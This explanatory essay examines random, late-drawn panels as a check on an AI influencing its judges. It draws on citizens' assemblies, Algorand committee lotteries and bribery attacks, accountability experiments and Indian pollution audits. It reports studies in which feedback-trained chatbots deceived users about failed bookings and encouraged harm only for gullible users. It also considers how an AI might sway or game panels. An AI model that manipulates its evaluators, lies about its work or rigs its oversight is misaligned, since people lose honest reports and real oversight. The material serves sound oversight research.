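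Organisers sometimes reveal the possible panels before the draw so that the public will trust it. For a panel in Michigan, they prepared a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits from lottery machines to choose one. Volunteers could see beforehand how many of the panels they were on. This makes the process very transparent, and the list is anonymous. But once the list is published, anyone who can match its entries to people knows that the panel will be one of those 1,000. The draw should therefore take place soon after the list is published.

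Choosing at random from every valid panel doesn't make every seat unpredictable either. De Azevedo and Gölz compared their algorithm with LEGACY, LEXIMIN and Goldilocks on 47 pools. For all four algorithms, the highest chance of selection that any volunteer had in a pool was 100% at the median, so in at least half of the pools some volunteer was sure or practically sure of a seat before the draw. Quotas often make this unavoidable. If only one volunteer has a characteristic that the panel must include, every valid panel contains that person.

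An interested party who could identify a volunteer who was certain to be selected could treat them as a member already, whatever the date of the draw. This matters more when there are more such volunteers. One out of forty members will rarely decide a vote, though a persuasive one could sway others in discussion.

The randomness also made selection somewhat less fair. The lowest chance of selection in the median pool was 0.8%, compared with 5.2% for LEXIMIN. Organisers could also reduce the certain seats by sending more invitation letters, which costs money, or by dropping the quotas that are hardest to fill from the pool, which makes the panel less representative.

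### Seven replacements in Ireland

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, best known for its deliberations on abortion, had 99 members and a chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy. Unlike the British assembly, it recruited members door to door, using interviewers from the polling company RED C. According to the assembly's note on its method, each interviewer started at a random address in an assigned district, called at houses at a fixed interval, and chose at random within the household. Interviewers had quotas for gender, age and social class, and they couldn't accept direct applications or recruit friends or relatives together.

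Members kept leaving Ireland's Citizens' Assembly. According to its *Selection of members*, the organisers replaced 53 after the first meeting in October 2016, including 20 who had never attended. Thirteen new members joined for the weekend of 13 and 14 January 2018, when the assembly voted on how referendums should be run.

One RED C recruiter had found seven of the thirteen by telephone, through friends and family. The assembly's staff discovered one of the seven in a random check, and an audit then found the other six, as The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly chair has ‘full confidence’ in recruitment process* reported. RED C had also made checking calls to new members, but these did not stop the seven from taking their seats.

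In February 2018 the Citizens’ Assembly announced that the seven would play no further part. They had attended only that weekend, so the chair was satisfied that the earlier topics, including abortion, were unaffected, and so was the topic still to come. But the assembly could no longer say what the majority view had been on four of the January questions:

- how many referendums the state should hold at once, where 41.7% had chosen a maximum of two
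- how to count votes when a ballot offers more than two options, where 52% had chosen the single transferable vote
- whether to allow early voting, which the assembly had supported
- whether to spread voting over several days, which 51% had supported

With at most 99 members voting, a result of 52% to 48% is a lead of four votes, and seven of the voters should not have been there.

Neither the assembly's statement nor The Irish Times gives a motive, and the most likely explanation is that the recruiter took a shortcut over Christmas. RED C, quoted in The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens’ Assembly members not randomly recruited*, suspended the recruiter, called the episode an isolated incident and apologised. But someone with a motive could have used the same method. The recruiter added seven members, one more than the AI needed to win over in the bus example, without approaching any existing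 members. As with the Venetian boy who drew the lots, a persuader would only have to corrupt one person.

The replacements were easier to target than the original members, because a recruiter working at short notice had a few seats to fill, quotas to meet and much less attention from outside. Climate Assembly UK avoided a hurried search by relying on a reserve list from the same pool of volunteers. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose the alternates, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) studies how to choose a panel that will still be representative after some members have dropped out. Both papers are concerned with representation, but settling the replacements early would also give a corrupt recruiter less opportunity to interfere. The drawback is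 that the people on the list would know that they might be called.

The episode also damaged trust in decisions it had not affected. Anti-abortion campaigners called the assembly an "unrepresentative sham" and pointed out that RED C's own audit gave a sample of 99 a margin of error of 10%, which had been just as true before the episode. The assembly and RED C replied that the process was an exercise in deliberation, not an opinion poll. That is a fair response to the complaint about size, but the campaigners could now complain about honesty too.

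### Months between the draw and the vote

An Athenian juror heard the case and voted on the day he was drawn, whereas members of a citizens' assembly may meet over a long period and go home between meetings. Climate Assembly UK planned four weekends between late January and late March 2020. After the third, the pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the fourth and spread it over three weekends online, the last in mid-May. The members were therefore in place for at least three and a half months, too long to have kept them in a hotel.

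The Irish assembly was open to influence for longer still. The organisers fixed its five topics at the start and published each member's name and general area. Someone who cared about referendum procedure could have known many of the members' names for more than a year before they voted on that topic in January 2018. By then the assembly was closer to a standing panel than to one drawn late. Turnover reduced the risk a little, because any effort spent on members who left would have been wasted.

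The Irish organisers excluded anyone who had campaigned, was campaigning or intended to campaign on one of the topics, and asked about this again in a follow-up interview. They also excluded journalists, partly to prevent undue influence on other members. Interest groups could put their case openly in submissions to the whole assembly, and Laffoy asked members not to comment in public on a topic while they were considering it. These rules show that the organisers were worried about undue influence, but they are not evidence that anyone lobbied members in private. They would have done little to prevent such lobbying, because a phone call or a chat with a neighbour leaves no record.

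An assembly also has to let some people influence its members, because the members need to learn about the subject. In Birmingham, the public participation charity Involve ran the weekends, expert leads worked with the speakers on what they presented, and each table had a professional facilitator. The organisers changed the seating every day. When the naturalist David Attenborough met the members at the first weekend, he thanked them and answered questions about his life and work, but not about his views on how to reach net zero. The organisers had evidently considered his influence, but a visit from one of the most admired people in Britain may still have affected how seriously members took climate change.

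Bagg's worry about whoever trains the panel applies most strongly here. Someone who wanted to sway the assembly could spend months approaching members one by one, but it would be easier to become a speaker, which is legal and would reach all 108 members at once. If a member asked a chatbot at home to explain the evidence, the chatbot's maker would have a similar opportunity, and nobody would be there to argue the other side.

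Even a successful campaign might have achieved little, because both assemblies only advised. The committees that commissioned Climate Assembly UK wanted its recommendations to inform their scrutiny of the government, but the government could ignore those recommendations. In Ireland, the assembly's views on abortion went to parliament and the question was then put to a referendum in May 2018, so anyone who had won over the 99 members would still have had to persuade the voters.

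## Randomly chosen committees in Algorand

In the cryptocurrency Algorand, committee members vote once and then have no further role, and outsiders learn who they were only from their votes. By contrast, outsiders can know who sits on a citizens' assembly for months before it votes. In *Algorand*, Chen and Micali (2016) note that Athens, Florence and Venice filled offices by lot. Unlike those cities, Chen and Micali specified exactly what a corrupt opponent could do and proved that, under certain assumptions, their method would withstand it.

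### A ledger and an attacker

A cryptocurrency has no bank. Its users keep copies of a shared ledger of payments and regularly add new payments in batches called blocks. They have to agree on every block, because otherwise someone with one dollar could pay it to two people and show each of them a different ledger. Having millions of users vote on each block would be slow, and the vote would be easy to rig because anyone can open thousands of accounts under false names.

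Gilad, Hemo and colleagues (2017), in another paper called *Algorand*, describe a working prototype that deals with both problems. A lottery picks a committee of about 2,000 to vote for everyone, and each unit of currency counts as one ticket, so splitting money among many accounts gains nothing. But in a network of 500,000 users, an attacker who knew the 2,000 members could take over the ledger by corrupting just 0.4% of the users.

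Chen and Micali assume an attacker who can corrupt any user instantly, coordinate all the corrupted users perfectly and, within limits, decide when messages arrive. Cryptographers call this attacker adaptive, because it can pick new victims after learning who matters. The attacker cannot forge an honest user's signature or recall a message an honest user has sent, and honest users must keep more than two-thirds of the money. Chen and Micali admit that instant corruption is a pessimistic assumption, since taking over someone's computer takes time.

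### How members find out that they are members

The lottery relies on a verifiable random function, which combines a user's secret key with a public random number called the seed to produce a random-looking result and a short proof. Nobody without the key can predict the result, and the user can't get a different one from the same inputs. Anyone can check the proof with the user's public key.

For each step of the voting, a user's software runs this calculation on the seed, the round and the step. Suppose there are a billion units of currency and the committee should have 2,000 votes. Each unit then has a 1 in 500,000 chance of earning a vote. For a user with 10,000 units, a result below 0.9802 means no vote, one between 0.9802 and 0.9998 means one vote, and a higher one means two or more. The user therefore gets onto about one committee in fifty.

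Nobody announces the winners. A user who has won simply votes and attaches the proof, and other users ignore votes without a valid one.

Algorand's draw is secret rather than late, because the seed settles the result before the members vote. This makes no difference to an attacker who has to find the members, but members can find out early that they will serve. In the prototype, the lottery seed changes only every 1,000 rounds, so at 22 seconds a round, some users could know about six hours in advance.

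### Why corrupting a member comes too late

A round of voting goes like this:

1. The private lottery picks about 26 users to propose a block and ranks them.
2. Members of the first committee vote for the highest-ranked block they have received. Each member sends one short signed message, with the proof of membership attached.
3. The message spreads from computer to computer. The attacker now knows who the member is and can corrupt them at once, but the vote is already out. Chen and Micali compare this to a government trying to take back a message that WikiLeaks has spread.
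4. A separate lottery has picked another committee for the next step. Its members count the votes so far and cast their own. The attacker doesn't know who they are, and the member just corrupted is no likelier than before to be one of them.
5. The steps continue until one option gets more than 68.5% of the expected votes. A larger committee of about 10,000 then confirms the block, with a threshold of 74%.

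This takes four steps if the top-ranked proposer is honest and the network is working well, and about thirteen on average if an attacker is as obstructive and lucky as possible.

The attacker could still make a corrupted member sign a second, contradictory vote for a step in which they had already served. With enough of these votes, the attacker could produce a false record of the decision. Chen and Micali prevent this by having members sign each vote with a single-use key and then destroy the key. Gilad and colleagues left the problem for future work. The Algorand Foundation's *Pixel*, which summarises a 2020 paper on signatures, still describes corruption after the vote as a common threat to networks of this kind.

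Users who propose blocks are easier to target than voters, because a block is too big to send in one piece. A very fast attacker could notice someone starting to send a block and disconnect them before they finished. Gilad and colleagues' promise that the network will keep running therefore depends on such an attack taking longer than the few seconds needed to send a block.

Algorand can use each committee only once because its members need nothing from each other except the published votes. A panel judging a city's bus routes would need to hear evidence and discuss it, so organisers couldn't replace its members each time one of them spoke.

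### How much money has to be honest

Gilad and colleagues chose their committee sizes on the assumption that honest users own 80% of the money. A committee with 2,000 expected votes then has about 1,600 honest ones, and a block needs more than 1,370 votes to be approved. The committee must meet two conditions. Honest votes alone must exceed 1,370, or the attacker could stall the network by staying silent. Half the honest votes plus all the dishonest ones must total no more than 1,370, or the attacker could split the honest members between two blocks and get both approved. The lottery produces a committee that breaks either condition about five times in a billion.

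The next table shows how quickly the chance of failing the first condition rises as honest users' share of the money falls. The calculation treats the number of honest votes as a Poisson variable, which describes the number of winners when there are many tickets, each with a tiny chance of winning.

| Honest share of the money | Expected honest votes | Chance that they fall short of the threshold |
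|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,600 | about 2 in a billion |
| 75% | 1,500 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 70% | 1,400 | 22% |
| 65% | 1,300 | 97% |

Larger committees would help if honest users held 70% of the money, but not if they held 65%, because the threshold has to stay above two-thirds. An attacker with 40% of the money would have about 800 votes on each committee. By splitting the 1,200 honest votes evenly between two competing blocks and voting for both, the attacker could give each block 1,400 votes in the same step. A secret lottery wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker already owns enough of the pool and doesn't need to know who the members are.

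Against an attacker with less, the lottery reduces the effect of each corruption, much as a late draw does in the bus example. If 500,000 users have equal amounts of money and the attacker corrupts 100,000 of them at random, about 400 of the 2,000 votes will be dishonest. Gilad and colleagues point out that the richest 0.1% of Americans own about 20% of the country's wealth, so about 300,000 people would have to conspire to control the same share. This comparison may be too reassuring, because a new currency can have a few very large holders.

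The guarantees also require that honest users' software has no bugs and that the network works reasonably well. Attackers may control all communication for a day or even a week, but a few hours of normal service must follow.

### Bribes for whoever is picked

Algorand's security proof assumes that users are honest until the attacker chooses to corrupt them. Bagaria, Dembo and colleagues (2019), in *Proof-of-Stake Longest Chain Protocols*, object that users can also offer to be corrupted. Committee members know that the lottery has picked them, so an attacker could set up a website that pays anyone who posts proof of a seat, without having to find the members.

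They describe two attacks on Algorand. In the first, the attacker makes a payment in one block and leaves it out of a rival block. Honest members approve the block with the payment, and the attacker receives the goods. The attacker then uses bribed members from a different step to approve the rival block, which reverses the payment. This requires bribing two-thirds of a single committee. None of the bribed members has signed two contradictory votes, so the ledger holds no evidence for punishing them. Gilad and colleagues' larger final committee should make this attack harder.

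In the second attack, the attacker pays a third of a committee to stay silent, which stalls the network, and demands a ransom to stop. If everyone else votes, about 630 silent votes out of 2,000 are enough. At $1,000 each, that would cost $630,000 for one step, however many users the network has. The attacker would have to pay again at each step to keep the network stalled.

The lottery's proof of membership makes the bribe easier to arrange. The briber can check that a member has a seat and then see how they voted, since votes are public. An Athenian litigant could not check how a juror voted. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) describes these proofs as making committee membership "portable evidence", which is as useful to a briber as to honest users counting votes.

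Bagaria and colleagues stress that the bribed members may own a negligible share of the money. This is true of the members who get paid, but it makes the attack look easier than it is. A large committee drawn at random has roughly the same makeup as the pool, so a third of its members will accept a bribe only if the owners of about a third of all the money would accept one. The table above also applies here if the honest share is taken to mean the share of money owned by people who would refuse. The offer almost never stalls a step when that share is 80%, but it succeeds about one time in five when the share is 70%.

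The attacker pays only the people picked, but needs a large part of the pool to be willing to take a bribe. How many would take one is an open question. A user with $500 in the currency has at most $500 to lose if it collapses, so an offer of $1,000 for staying silent would be tempting. Silence also looks the same as a lost connection. Gilad and colleagues also leave open whether and how to reward members for voting.

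Chen and Micali's one-time keys wouldn't help, because the member takes the bribe before voting. Bagaria and colleagues suggest a different kind of ledger, in which users learn only shortly beforehand that they may add a block, and many blocks have to follow before a payment counts as final. An attacker then couldn't bribe enough future winners in advance. But the network has to renew its random numbers often, which gives an attacker more chances to influence them. If it renews them with every block, the system is secure only against attackers with less than about 27% of the money. Renewing them every ten blocks raises this limit to 39%, but lets users learn further ahead that they have won.

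Researchers are still working on bribery. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) is about making bribes unattractive. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) is about bribes paid through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can pay out automatically, so the briber and the committee member don't have to trust each other.

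*Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) describes how Algorand privately selects a new committee at each step, and concludes that an attacker can't target members because their names are secret. That conclusion holds only if the attacker has to find the members. An attacker could instead advertise for members to come forward.

### Where the seed comes from

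Anyone who could choose the seed could choose the committees. Chen and Micali show how this might happen if the seed were computed only from the payments in the latest block. An attacker who controlled the user about to write that block could add a trivial payment between two of their own accounts, see who would win the next lottery, and try again with another payment. With 10% of the money, the attacker would have about a 65% chance of finding a winning version within ten attempts and more than 99% within fifty. Because computers can make thousands of attempts quickly, Chen and Micali warn that even an attacker with a thousandth of the money could win every time.

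Algorand computes each new seed from the previous one using the secret key of the user who proposes the block. The user must have chosen that key well in advance and can produce only one valid result, which anyone can check. But a dishonest proposer can cause the network to reject the block, in which case the network computes the new seed by a fixed public formula. The proposer can therefore choose between two seeds, which raises a 10% chance of winning the next lottery to about 19%. An attacker with several highly ranked proposers has more options. Chen and Micali prove that if 80% of users are honest, an honest user will still write the block more than 74% of the time.

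### A draw that outsiders can check

People can run a checkable draw without a cryptocurrency. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes a method of running such a draw for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Each year the IETF picks ten voting members of its nominations committee at random from volunteers.

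A simple draw of this kind could pick a citizens' panel from 1,700 volunteers:

1. The organisers publish a final list, numbered from 0 to 1,699. They can use code numbers to protect names.
2. They announce which future public event will supply the randomness, for example the national lottery on a certain Saturday, and exactly how to write down its result.
3. After the event, anyone can put the result, followed by the number 1, through a standard hash function, which turns any text into a large random-looking number.
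4. They divide that number by 1,700, and the remainder identifies the first panel member. If the number were 35,912,407, the remainder would be 1,607.
5. They remove that volunteer from the list, renumber it, and repeat with the number 2 and a list of 1,699.

Everyone who follows these steps gets the same panel, so nobody has to trust the organisers' account of the draw. No one can work out the panel before the lottery, so the draw is late if the AI has finished acting by that Saturday. The IETF's *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, a draft revision of Eastlake's document, adds a way to hold further rounds without making them predictable. Organisers could choose replacements in a similar way, which would have ruled out the Irish recruiter's telephone calls.

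All this fails if someone can learn the lottery result early or choose it. Someone who learned it early could work out who was on the panel and approach the members before anyone else knew their names, and someone who could choose it could try different results until one produced a friendly panel. In the bus example, an AI that knew every resident's opinion and could choose among ten results would have the same 82% chance of approval as one that resubmitted its routes to ten panels.

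Outsiders checking the draw would not notice a rigged number, because they can confirm only that the panel follows from the number published. In Venice, someone might have seen a planted boy mishandling the balls. The organisers could also cheat by changing the list after the lottery, since removing one volunteer would change nearly all the remainders, so the list has to be final beforehand.

Using several sources of random numbers, such as a lottery and the day's share prices, protects against someone who controls one of the earlier ones. But whoever controls the last number can see all the others first and choose a number that produces the panel they prefer. Organisers should therefore put the source that is hardest to manipulate last.

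## Experiments on people who do not know or choose their judge

The Athenians and the designers of Algorand both expected people who couldn't identify the deciders to stop trying to win them over one by one. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied what people do instead by asking them to justify their opinions to someone whose views they either know or don't know. Economists have also run a large field experiment in India in which polluting factories could no longer choose their own inspectors.

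### Justifying an opinion to a stranger

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify your views to someone. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises one of his 1983 studies, in which people who expected to answer to a known liberal or conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's, without thinking in more complex ways. People who knew nothing about the other person's views did not shift their positions, but they did think about the question in more complex ways.

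Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, made a similar comparison with 325 people. The participants gave their views on four issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four audiences:

- No audience. The answers were anonymous and would go to researchers at another institution.
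- An unknown audience. The participant would have to justify their opinions, on tape, to another participant.
- A liberal audience. The same, but the researchers added that the other participant held liberal views on issues like these.
- A conservative audience. The same, with the opposite views.

Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue and then rated the policies on seven-point scales, such as one from unfair to fair. The other half rated the policies first and wrote afterwards.

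The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for how many sides of the issue a person saw and how well they connected them. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between wanting to punish terrible crimes and fearing that an innocent person would be executed scored 3, and someone who worked out when each concern should prevail scored 5. Nobody scored 7. The table shows the averages, where higher ratings mean more liberal views.

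| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Rating, thoughts first | Rating, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among those who wrote first, people expecting a liberal audience gave ratings 0.69 points more liberal than people with no audience, and people expecting a conservative one gave ratings 0.43 points less liberal. People with an unknown audience gave nearly the same ratings as people with no audience but wrote the most complex thoughts. Their complexity scores were only about half a point higher, though, and the average of 2.05 is below the level at which a writer clearly sees two sides.

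Not knowing the audience's views may also be only part of the cause. Most participants leaned liberal, so most of those facing a conservative could expect an argument. About 75% of the thoughts they listed were on the dominant side, much the same as for people facing an unknown audience, compared with 82% for people with no audience. They scored lower on complexity than people facing an unknown audience, but simply expecting disagreement still seems to make people consider the other side.

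By contrast, people who rated the policies first did not move noticeably towards either known audience, and those facing any audience wrote simpler thoughts than those facing none. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that people who have already taken a stand spend their effort defending it. They had expected people to move towards a known audience almost automatically, but this happened only when participants had time to think beforehand. They infer that these participants imagined how the other person saw the issue and absorbed some of that view.

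### Guessing what the judge thinks

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know the judge's views can still guess them, and that they might move towards the middle of the scale to avoid a sharp disagreement.

Their averages are some evidence against the drift. With an unknown audience, the average rating moved from 4.80 to 4.68, which is 15% of the way to the scale's midpoint of 4. But the average would not show a shift towards a guessed typical partner. If all the participants moved halfway towards the group's average view, the average would stay the same and only the spread of opinion would shrink. The group's average would have been a sensible guess, because participants expected to talk to another participant.

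*An Examination of the Effects of Accountability when Auditors are Uncertain* found clearer signs of guessing among financial auditors who had to account for their judgments to superiors whose views they were unsure of. Accountability brought their judgments closer to the ones they thought their superiors would make, but it did not significantly change how they processed information. The more careful thinking that Tetlock found with unknown audiences therefore did not appear, and the auditors conformed in the situation where his theory makes conformity least likely. Auditors may guess better than laboratory participants because they know what partners in their profession tend to want.

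A judge drawn late from a large pool probably falls between these two cases. Nobody knows who will serve, but anyone can read an opinion poll of the pool.

### When accountability helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability weakens people's biases, strengthens them or has no effect. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock summarized when it helps. People have to respect the audience, not know its views and have no earlier position to defend. He thinks most forms of accountability don't help.

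In Tetlock's study of a murder trial, which Psych Safety also describes, accountability made people weigh the evidence more carefully only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence.

When these conditions hold, accountability can improve judgment. A review on the National Academies site lists studies in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. But it calls the findings as a whole a "patchwork quilt", and some of the effects are harmful. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that irrelevant facts distracted accountable people more when they made predictions, perhaps because they were trying to take everything into account. Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance reviews.

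Laboratory results may also fail to hold in other settings. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from several advertising agencies as participants. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress whatever the people they felt answerable to would accept.

A late draw meets one of Tetlock's conditions, that people don't know the individual judge's views. It doesn't make people respect the panel, and it can't help someone who is already committed to a position. None of these experiments tested a late draw directly, since the researchers varied what participants knew about their audience, not when the audience was chosen.

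### Polluting factories and their auditors

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures what its chimneys and pipes emit, and reports to the state regulator. Until the experiment, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, so it could choose one it expected to report favorably.

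Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles, and randomly assigned 233 to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory. Other factories reported paying about 24,000, less than a proper audit usually cost.
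3. Independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories that still chose their own auditors. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, the auditors reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, but the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

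The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting evidently continued, because auditors still placed 39% of the particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

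The factories then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

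The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. Honest reports changed behaviour where reporting high pollution had serious consequences. The regulator closed factories, cut off their power or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it.

### How much the lot contributed

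Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the lottery's effect. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would not have worked alone. If auditors were assigned by lot but earned less than an audit cost, they would still have had a reason to invent readings. If factories still hired their own auditors, re-measurement would have deterred false readings only weakly, because auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency.

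The only separate evidence is about the other parts of the new system. Reported pollution under that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. The lottery had already been running for a year, so it can't explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the re-measurements improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately in factories under the old system, though not in those under the new one. Apparently they had realised that the colleges might check the old-system factories too.

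The lottery probably helped by stopping factories from choosing or dismissing their auditors. A fixed rota run by the regulator would have done that too. Random assignment is harder for an official to manipulate in someone's favour, but the experiment did not compare the two methods.

The assignment was also an early draw. The researchers allocated auditors at the start of each year and auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could know who was coming and offer a bribe, or run its filters properly on the day of the visit. The re-measurement most resembled a late draw, because an auditor had to file a reading without knowing whether a college would check it. If the checks were independent, an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

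The lottery picked which readings the colleges would re-measure, but the colleges were a small group that the auditors could get to know. Duflo and colleagues warn that the improvement might fade in the long run if auditors and colleges began to collude.

### What carries over to an AI

The psychological findings apply least well to AI, because some of the effect on people seems to come from worry about how they look. Accountable participants in the 1989 experiment were more nervous and embarrassed than the others, and among those who wrote their thoughts before rating the policies for an unknown audience, socially anxious people thought in the most complex ways. AI models can learn through training to adapt to particular evaluators, but these experiments give no reason to expect an AI to think harder because it does not know its judge.

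A less emotional reason to prepare for an unknown judge is that a case answering several kinds of objection is more likely to succeed. This would apply to any system that benefits from approval. Such a system would also have reason to guess its judges' views, and an AI could be much better at guessing than the participants were. To win a majority on a panel of 101, it would be most useful to understand the resident in the middle of the range of opinion, and a system that talks to much of the city every day could know that resident's views well. It might then design routes that suit the middle resident, which is close to what the panel is for. Or it might keep its routes and describe them in whatever terms that resident likes to hear, which would be broad influence.

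In the interview with Beck, Tetlock describes "elastic-band" shifts, in which people adopt an audience's views and return to their own once the audience has gone. Drawing the panel after the AI has acted gives some protection against this, since the AI finishes the act before it has an audience to please. This protects only that act, and the AI could still behave differently afterwards.

The participants who took a stand first mostly defended it in their explanations, and an AI that must explain itself to a panel after acting may do the same. Organisers could require the AI to record the main objections to its plan before choosing it, and give the panel that record. Whether this would make an AI's reasoning more balanced, as it did for people facing an unknown audience, is untested.

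The Gujarat results depend less on human feelings, because the factories and auditors responded to money and penalties. An AI in training also responds to rewards, so it seems sensible to deny it any say over who judges it and to make sure a bad verdict has consequences. The re-measurements are harder to copy. They worked because two careful inspectors at the same pipe should get nearly the same number. A city could have a second random panel judge some of the bus plans again, but if 45% of residents approve of a plan, two honest panels of 101 would disagree about 26% of the time by chance alone. A single disagreement would therefore be poor evidence that the AI had influenced the first panel.

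## AI models that learn to work on particular people

People in Tetlock's experiments shifted their stated views towards those of a listener whose politics they knew. AI models can learn to do something similar, and sometimes much worse, when the person they are talking to also rates them. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations. The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether a model persuades people better when it knows who they are.

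### A chatbot trained to please its users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings like those users give. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training kept almost all its answers harmless. Other language models played the users, because repeated training on real people would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

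Training went in rounds:

1. The chatbot talked with many simulated users, each with a different background and problem.
2. The simulator estimated how satisfied each user would be.
3. The researchers labelled the best-liked conversations thumbs up and the least-liked thumbs down.
4. A training method called KTO made the chatbot more likely to reply in the first way and less likely to reply in the second.
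5. The updated chatbot began the next round.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drugs or theft, and gave it good ratings if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them to give in and even offering tips. In another, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking because mentioning the error brought bad ratings.

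Not every user would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups and gave the chatbot background notes on each person. The notes described the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the second as people who made their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging drug use.

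When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave the other 98% suitable advice. It treated two users in these different ways when they differed only in the character described in the notes. The result held when the notes didn't say that the users were gullible, and it showed little sign of weakening when gullible users were an even smaller share.

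An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose independent users give a thumbs up to 80% of sound advice and 10% of encouragement, while gullible users give a thumbs up to 20% of sound advice and 90% of encouragement.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval when 2% of users are gullible |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the gullible | 80.2% |

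The last policy does best whatever the size of the gullible group, as long as the chatbot can recognise its members. A smaller group reduces the average gain, but the gain from each gullible user stays at 70 percentage points.

In this experiment, each user is in effect a panel of one, whom the chatbot can identify before it acts. Suppose instead that a stranger drawn from the same population rated each conversation afterwards, judging the advice as if it were meant for them. Encouraging a gullible user would then get 11.6% approval and sound advice 78.8%, so the chatbot would gain nothing by singling anyone out. This depends on the stranger noticing harmful advice, which some of the outside judges that Williams and colleagues tested found difficult.

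### Remedies that failed and remedies that helped

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbots' scores on public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever the user thinks. When only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbots' scores on these tests were already no different from before training, because the tests contained nothing to trigger the harmful replies.

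They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the training conversations and remove harmful ones. This often helped, but some chatbots learned behaviour that the judge did not catch. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Borderline conversations that the judge had passed could still teach the therapy chatbot to encourage harm.

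Like the outside judge, a panel drawn after the AI has acted would have no personal stake in the conversation, but it could object only to what it recognised as harmful. Reading the AI's reasoning might not help much. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private scratchpad, the reasoning it wrote there nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

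Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later tested whether the result holds for other models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, they trained 11 open models in three of the same settings, with half the simulated users open to manipulation. The models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Another AI model scored how harmful each reply was, and its scores agreed with those of three human raters almost as well as the humans agreed with one another. They measured exploitation as the gap between the scores for replies to manipulable users and those for replies to everyone else.

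Larger models exploited people less in the therapy setting, but more in the two settings where users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time or talked about politics. The rank correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84 for therapy, 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. A correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model exploited people more, and −1 that every larger model exploited them less.

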